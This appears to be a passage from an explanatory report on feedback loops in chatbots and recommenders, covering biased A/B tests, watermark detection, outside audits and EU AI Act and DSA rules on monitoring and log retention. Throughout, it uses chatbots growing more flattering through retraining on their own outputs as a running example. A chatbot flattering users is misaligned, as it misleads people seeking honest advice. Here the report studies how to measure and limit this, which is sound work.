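An ordinary A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of a system, assumes that one group's treatment does not affect the other. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "symbiosis bias" for the error that results when both versions learn from one pool of data.

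Let Y(z, d) be the outcome for a user who gets version z when the system has learned from data d. The company wants to know

Y(1, d₁) − Y(0, d₀),

where d₁ is the data that would exist if everyone had version 1, and d₀ the data if everyone had version 0. An ordinary test compares Y(1, d_mix) with Y(0, d_mix), because both groups contribute to the same mixed data.

Suppose training on ratings of the flattering version would make the next model 6 points more flattering. To test for this, the company gives half its users a frank version, pools everyone's ratings and trains one successor, which is 3 points more flattering. Both groups receive this successor, so the test finds no difference between them, even though giving everyone the frank version would have prevented the 6-point increase. Ordinary tests also miss loops through web pages, because both groups' chatbots search the same web.

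Brennan and colleagues found signs of such leakage in a large commercial recommender. The test promoted recently published content in some countries and left the algorithm unchanged in others. People in the unchanged countries also began to see more recent content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of people in the countries where it was promoted. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after correlation is not rigorous proof.

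Shared data can even make the worse version win the test. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, compare a "greedy" recommender, which always shows whatever has done best so far, with one that sometimes tries alternatives. On its own, the greedy recommender can get stuck on a poor item, and its losses grow in proportion to time. When the two share data, it learns from the other's experiments without taking the losses they cause, and its expected losses stay below a fixed limit. The recommender that explores then looks worse, although it would do better if every user had it. If the worse recommender is the one that explores too much, the better one still wins the test.

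They also propose a check that fits how companies already release software. As a company moves more users to the version that appeared to win the test, overall performance should improve. If it gets worse, the test probably picked the wrong version. The proofs cover simple recommenders with a fixed list of options, so they give reason to suspect the same problem in chatbots but don't measure it there.

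Several designs keep the loops apart:

| Design | What the company does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data diversion | Trains each version only on its own users' data | Each version has less data |
| User and content split | Also gives each group its own half of the items | Each version has fewer items to offer |
| Clusters | Gives whole countries or communities one version | Fewer independent units, and some leakage between them |
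| Time switching | Gives everyone one version, then the other | Effects carry over into the next period |

In one set of Brennan and colleagues' simulations, the first three designs all reduced the bias. Splitting users and content usually reduced it most, and clustering least. But the two designs that divide the data can create a new bias, because recommenders get worse with less data, and this affects the smaller group's recommender more. A company can limit this new bias by comparing two equally small groups and leaving everyone else out of the analysis.

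*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) keeps the pooled data but weights it. A model predicts the probability that each data point came from each version, and each version then trains mostly on data it could have produced. Brennan and colleagues note that these probabilities may be hard to estimate.

For a chatbot, languages might make good clusters, since people who write in Finnish and people who write in Korean mostly read different pages. But a company would have few such clusters and would need to train separate successors on their logs. Doing this only for a late stage of training, or with a smaller model, would cost much less than training two frontier models from scratch. Time switching suits fast loops, such as Cursor's, better than slow ones, because memories and web pages from a flattering month persist into the frank month that follows,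 and demand for advice may also change with the season.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

The designs above compare two versions. A company may also want to know how strongly its current model affects its next one, since this determines whether repeated retraining converges. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect and the uncertainty it creates.

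Their method, policy perturbation, deploys slightly altered copies of the model alongside the original and compares the data that result. For a model with one parameter, let g be how far the retrained parameter moves when the deployed one moves by one unit. If g = 0.5, an error of 0.1 in this model produces an error of about 0.05 in the next, on top of the next model's own sampling error. The variance V of the estimate therefore follows

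V_{t+1} = g² · V_t + S,

where S is the variance from one round's limited sample. With g = 0.57, V settles at S / (1 − 0.57²), or about 1.48S, so a correct confidence interval is about 22% wider than one that ignores earlier rounds.

Gao and colleagues tested this in a simulated lending market with feedback of about that strength. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 88.8% of the time when the calculation left out earlier rounds, and 94.7% with the correction. An interval calculated after a single round contained the stable model only 4.4% of the time, because the process was still far from converging.

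The language-model test used a small frozen Qwen model that could answer in a fast or a slow mode. A separate program, the router, chose the mode. For each maths or general-knowledge question, the router chose a mode five times, and the model answered each time. A fixed formula picked the best answer, and the mode that produced it became a training example for the next router. Each router's choices therefore affected what the next one learned from.

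The feedback was weak, with an average strength of about 0.07. The router chose the slow mode for 50% of questions at the start and 53% at the stable point. Intervals from one round contained the stable router 84.9% of the time. After 55 rounds, they contained it 98.6% of the time, with or without the correction for earlier errors, so the improvement here came from repeated retraining.

This experiment is still far from a test on a deployed chatbot, because it had no users and the router had only a handful of parameters. Gao and colleagues could also calculate the effect of the router's choices from the known routing rule, so they did not need to perturb the policy. A company could not perturb billions of weights one by one, but it could vary a single behaviour, such as how readily the model praises users, and measure how much the next model changes in response.

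*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) addresses the simpler question of whether a system causes any of the drift in its inputs. Its detector, CheckerBoard, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It divides the inputs into bands, gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If a kind of input becomes more common whenever it gets a certain prediction, the predictions are probably the cause, because ordinary drift would not be expected to follow the swaps.

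The detector reliably found strong simulated feedback, and sudden outside changes had little effect on its performance unless they came faster than the swaps. It also reported feedback in 0–20% of runs that had none, although the test's threshold was set at 1%. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this rate low, but a company that checked 20 channels could investigate several loops that do not exist. The detector also failed on a credit card dataset in which only 0.172% of cases were fraud. It can miss feedback in a system that has already settled, because the inputs are no longer changing.

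CheckerBoard requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be unacceptable for medical advice. A chatbot company could instead alternate between two acceptable styles, such as short and long answers, and check whether the queries change with the style.

A third measure describes how far a company can move its users at all. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this power as

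P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ].

Here z(u) is user u's current data, z_f(u) is the data that user would have if the company took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. The formula averages this distance over all users U and takes the largest average that any available action could produce. The company can't try every action, but testing any one of them gives a lower bound. In the holdout above, the franker version changed the advice share by 8 points. If that is the average change per user, the company's power over this share is at least 8 points. It may be greater, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

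Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power, or ability to change people, gains little by trying to steer them instead of learning from existing data. Under their assumptions, competition can reduce this power to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. However, measuring this power doesn't show whether changes in people feed back into the company's model.

### Labels and watermarks

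Replay and holdouts work better when the company knows which inputs came from its own model. It can label each memory entry with the conversation and model version that produced it, and with whether the user or the model supplied the content. In the flattery example, a second replay could then remove only the entries that came from the model's earlier replies. If flattery again falls by 2 points, those entries explain the effect. If it does not fall, memory increases flattery for some other reason, such as notes about users' difficult circumstances.

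Web pages rarely carry such labels. Contamination measures in retrieval experiments depend on researchers knowing which pages a model wrote, and general AI detectors cannot identify which model wrote a page. Watermarks can partly solve this problem. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words would do equally well, a secret key and the preceding few words determine which one Claude uses. The text looks normal to readers, but anyone with the key can calculate how likely it is that Claude was involved. Anthropic could use the key to search a retrieval corpus for Claude's own text.

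The watermark is weak in short, factual or lightly edited text and in most code, and a complete rewrite removes it. It contains no information about the user or the chat, so a company cannot use it to link a page to a particular answer.

Watermarks can also persist in the weights of a model trained on marked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) used a method that marks a random quarter of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, based on the key, and makes those tokens more likely. A model trained on the resulting text learns a slight preference for the same tokens in the same contexts. An unrelated model should produce about 2,500 green tokens in 10,000 predictions. A count of 2,700 would occur by chance only about twice in a million tests.

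Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on a mixture of marked and unmarked text. When 5% of the training text was marked, they used the model's weights to detect a signal that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tests, even without knowing which text the model had seen. When they could only read the model's answers, about 10% of the text had to be marked. A company testing a successor to its own model has both the weights and the marked text, and in that setting 1% was more than enough. But *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) notes that detection depends on the marked share of all training text, which could be tiny for a frontier model.

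The test can also give false positives. When Sander and colleagues counted tokens that a model could have copied from marked prompts, models that had never trained on marked text seemed almost certain to have done so. Excluding those tokens solved the problem. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another cause. The usual calculation is valid only if the watermark acts on each token separately. Otherwise, a model that writes like the marked one can choose too many green tokens even if it never trained on marked text. Successive models from one company often write alike, so the company should run the same test on a successor trained without the marked text.

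Later methods detect weaker traces. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) calculate how training a small reference model on a suspect model's answers would change the small model's weights. They then check whether this change is closer to the change produced by text marked with the real key than to those produced by text marked with decoy keys. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) instead tests individual texts written by a model that was trained on marked output.

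*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li et al., 2026) traces one model's influence on a later model that never sees its text. An evaluating model scores a student model's answers and adds or subtracts 5% of the scale according to a harmless feature, such as quotation mark style or the method used to solve a problem. The student gradually adopts the preferred feature. An automated reward spread OpenAI's goblins through this kind of channel.

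| Test | Detected after marked training | Flagged without it |
|---|---|---|
| *Watermark Basins*, mark based on one preceding token | 79% of models | 0.1% (set in advance) |
| *Watermark Basins*, mark based on three preceding tokens | 45% of models | 0.1% (set in advance) |
| Sander and colleagues' test on the same models | 29% and 1.3% | 0.1% (set in advance) |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | 79–81% of texts | 1.3–1.4% of texts |
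| *Radioactive Feedback* | 8 of 8 models | 0 of 40 models |

The evidence for the last row is limited. None of the 40 unmarked models triggered a false alarm, but with so few models the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. The students in *Watermark Basins* learned mathematical reasoning directly from marked answers, which should leave a stronger trace than a few marked pages in a large training set. Further training on unmarked text also weakened the test when it relied on the model's answers alone.

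A watermark in a successor proves that the earlier model's text reached its training data, but not that the text made the successor more flattering, since a preference for green tokens is harmless in itself. To find out whether the text had that effect, the company would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the marked text and one with other text in its place, and compare how often they flatter people who ask for the same advice.

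## What outsiders can examine and what the law requires

Outside researchers cannot run most of the tests described above, because the company holds the logs, the search index and the watermark key. They can still open accounts, ask users for their records, change what appears in a browser, and send public questions.

### Four audits that need no access to logs

| Method | Queries | Retrieval | Memory | Training on logs |
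|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Donated conversations | Yes, for donors | Partly | Yes | No |
| Browser extensions | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Repeated public queries | No | Yes, for cited pages | No | No |

An auditor can script several accounts, give each a different history, and ask the same question from each one, much as the YouTube study did with bots. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened ChatGPT accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds. It also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's developer interface and rated 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. But it had no matching accounts with other histories, so it couldn't show how the histories affected the replies.

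Jain and colleagues made that comparison in 2025, though not on live accounts. They added real students' histories to the models' inputs and found that memory profiles made most of the models more sycophantic. They generated the profiles with their own software, so Google's memory feature might behave differently.

An auditor running a live version would need about 490 accounts in each group, with one reply from each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flattery from 10% to 16%. Extra replies from the same account add less, because they share a history. Scripted accounts also can't show how answers change people's questions, because their own questions are set in advance.

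Donated conversations contain real people's reactions. European privacy law lets people request their data from a company, and they can then donate it to researchers. Dash and colleagues used data donated this way to find that ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked. Dated records can show whether an entry such as "prefers encouragement" came before or after the answers became more flattering, but not what the user would have asked after a different answer. Donors may also be as unusual as the people in WildChat.

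A browser extension can supply that missing comparison by hiding or altering answers for randomly chosen users. Piccardi and colleagues used one to rerank posts on X. For AI search, the Pew Research Center has studied browsing records, but without randomising. In its 2025 report, *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 900 US adults clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The gap may partly reflect the questions themselves, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question, and these may need fewer clicks anyway. Hiding the summary for a random half of users would rule out that explanation.

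An extension that replaces a chatbot's flattering answer with a frank one changes only what the user sees. The company's server still holds the flattering answer, which the model reads at the next turn and the memory software may store. Extensions don't have this problem with search results. The experiment can still show how people react to frank answers, but the conversation becomes less natural with each turn.

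Repeated public queries are the cheapest method and the best one for studying feedback through retrieval. Allaham and Diakopoulos used them to compare how often four chatbots cite AI-generated pages. Druck and Smith measured ChatGPT's citations twice, five months apart, and found that the share of AI-generated pages had risen. An auditor who also archives the answers can check whether pages cited later repeat the answers' wording. This method does not reveal pages that the model read but did not cite.

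None of these methods reliably detects training on logs. An auditor could mention an invented fact in many chats that the company may train on, and later ask the successor model about it. If the model reproduced the fact, and the fact appeared nowhere else, the chats must have reached the training data. If it didn't, the company might have filtered those chats out, or the model might not have memorised them.

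### What the companies publish about use

AI companies also publish statistics on how people use their chatbots. Anthropic produces many of its figures with a system called Clio, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which works without anyone reading the conversations:

1. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as the user's task.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
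3. A model writes a short description of each group and leaves out private details.
4. Software discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for personal information.

Analysts see only the groups. Anthropic's Economic Index uses this approach to match conversations to a US government list of job tasks. According to its September 2025 report, the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Better models, more trust among users or a change in who uses Claude could each have caused the rise.

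In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), software removed personal details from messages and a model then labelled the messages, so the researchers never read them. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, mostly because existing users changed what they asked. This is an adaptation effect, whereas the changes at Copilot came mostly from new users. The study doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answers caused its users to change what they asked.

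Category totals cannot show whether a chatbot's answers influence later questions, because they leave out which answer came before which question. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are flattering, and 60% of the next day's questions ask for advice. The rate could be 70% after flattering answers and 50% after frank ones, or 60% after both. Both cases produce the same published total, but only the first suggests a feedback loop. Even then, people who want advice might attract more flattery, so a company would need to publish results from a randomised holdout to establish the cause.

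### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's rule on feedback loops applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and some AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A chatbot that suggests recipes is not high-risk, though the same model could be part of a high-risk hiring system.

Article 15(4) applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The rule covers only biased outputs, so a loop that makes answers more alike without making them biased might fall outside it.

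Other parts of Article 15 apply whether or not a system keeps learning after deployment. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their life and be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, which can make a model less reliable. On that reading, the developer of a frozen hiring system would still have to address a feedback loop that made it less accurate.

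Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* shows that these logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring after release. The article sets minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a hiring assistant might comply without storing the exact memory entries and documents behind each answer, which are needed to replay it.

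Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*). The law's recitals, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, describe this monitoring as key to managing risks from systems that continue to learn.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties:

| Provision | Who must comply | Applies from |
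|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 15 | Providers of Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 12 and 15 | Providers of Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper |

It is unclear in practice when Article 72 starts to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* accordingly lists it as already in force for some Annex I products. But Article 72 monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

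Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems released before the Chapter III dates unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could free existing systems from Article 72 as well. A system's stored notes can grow for years without any change to its design, so their growth alone may not end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

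### Whether a growing memory counts as learning

Article 15(4) describes a loop in which outputs influence later inputs. Persistent memory can affect a frozen model in this way. The rule covers a system with such memory only if it "continues to learn", a phrase the law does not define.

The argument against counting memory as learning starts from the law's definition of training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". Saving a note does not change any parameters. If every stored note counted as learning, even a program that stored a customer's name would "continue to learn", and the phrase would exclude very little.

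The argument for counting memory updates as learning after release is that the law regulates whole AI systems, and the memory software is part of the system even though it is not part of the model. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", without mentioning parameters. The customer-service agent that Tablan and colleagues tested fits this description well, since it improved by reading its own lessons.

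The second reading seems stronger for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, because a rule about loops would make little sense if a company could avoid it by storing lessons as text instead of weights. It is weaker for a saved name or address, which changes the information stored about one person but not how the system works. A sensible test might be whether the system's own results change how it handles later cases. Retrieval is harder to fit under either reading, since new web pages can change a system's answers even if the system stores nothing.

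Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so Recital 128 does not settle the matter. The recital also gives companies a reason to accept the broader reading, because changes that come from learning do not trigger a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the law's requirements) if the provider planned for them and assessed them in advance. The Commission's guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 could clarify how the law treats memory.

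### What researchers can request under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot on the list (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so as of early December 2026 researchers cannot yet use their right to ChatGPT data.

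*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two kinds of data access under Article 40. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections, or whether the company's measures against those risks work. Article 40(12) also covers unvetted researchers, including those at nonprofits, but only for publicly accessible data. Since most chats are private, researchers relying on Article 40(12) will learn little about queries or memory.

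The designation may not cover every conversation. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many chats never use it. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, though they acknowledge that this is unsettled. If the designation covers only search, researchers could study the retrieval route much more easily than the memory route.

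Researchers can already seek vetted access to data on Google's AI Overviews, because Google Search is a designated search engine. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using this access to study whether the summaries take clicks away from news sites. The answer also matters for the retrieval route, because sites that lose readers may publish less of the human writing that chatbots search.

The system is still new. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the Commission met companies in May 2026 to prepare for the first vetted requests. MLex's *VLOPs, search engines must ensure data access for researchers, EU rules say* (2025) explains that companies must publish catalogues of their data and that researchers may have to work in secure environments. Under Article 40(5), a company can also ask for changes to a request that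 would endanger confidential information such as trade secrets. A researcher who wants to know whether ChatGPT's answers change its users might learn more from the results of OpenAI's experiments than from millions of raw chats, and those results contain less personal information.

### Keeping logs and deleting them

Audits of slow loops need old records, but old conversations are among the most private records a company holds. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies may keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires, and people can often demand its deletion. The AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A successor model can take longer than that to appear, so the logs that shaped it may be deleted before anyone notices a problem.

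The 2026 amendments contain this conflict. Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, when strictly necessary to look for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. If the bias returned a year later through the same feedback loop, the company might no longer have the earlier data for comparison.

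The EU's AI Office can also order some companies to keep data it needs to check compliance with the AI Act. Its powers cover AI systems that are part of designated search engines, including ChatGPT. But it could not use these powers to preserve chats for general research, and an order to keep everything would break promises users relied on. A US court order did this in 2025, when the court hearing The New York Times's copyright case required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The requirement lasted several months.

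One compromise is to run the tests early, delete the conversations and keep only the results. This protects privacy well but works only for problems that someone thought to measure. OpenAI could trace the rise of the word "goblin" because it still had earlier answers to compare, and nobody would have counted that word in advance.

Another option is to keep complete records for a small random sample of users who agree to it. The company should sample users rather than individual messages, because a random 1% of messages would include both messages in a consecutive pair only once in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01), and the company could rarely see how an answer affected the next question. Keeping every message from 1% of users preserves those sequences and takes the same amount of storage.

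Consent and deletion still bias such a sample. People who discuss their health or relationships may be more likely to refuse or to delete their chats, and flattering advice can do the most harm on these subjects. The company could estimate the size of this gap by counting refusals and deletions, without keeping what people wrote.
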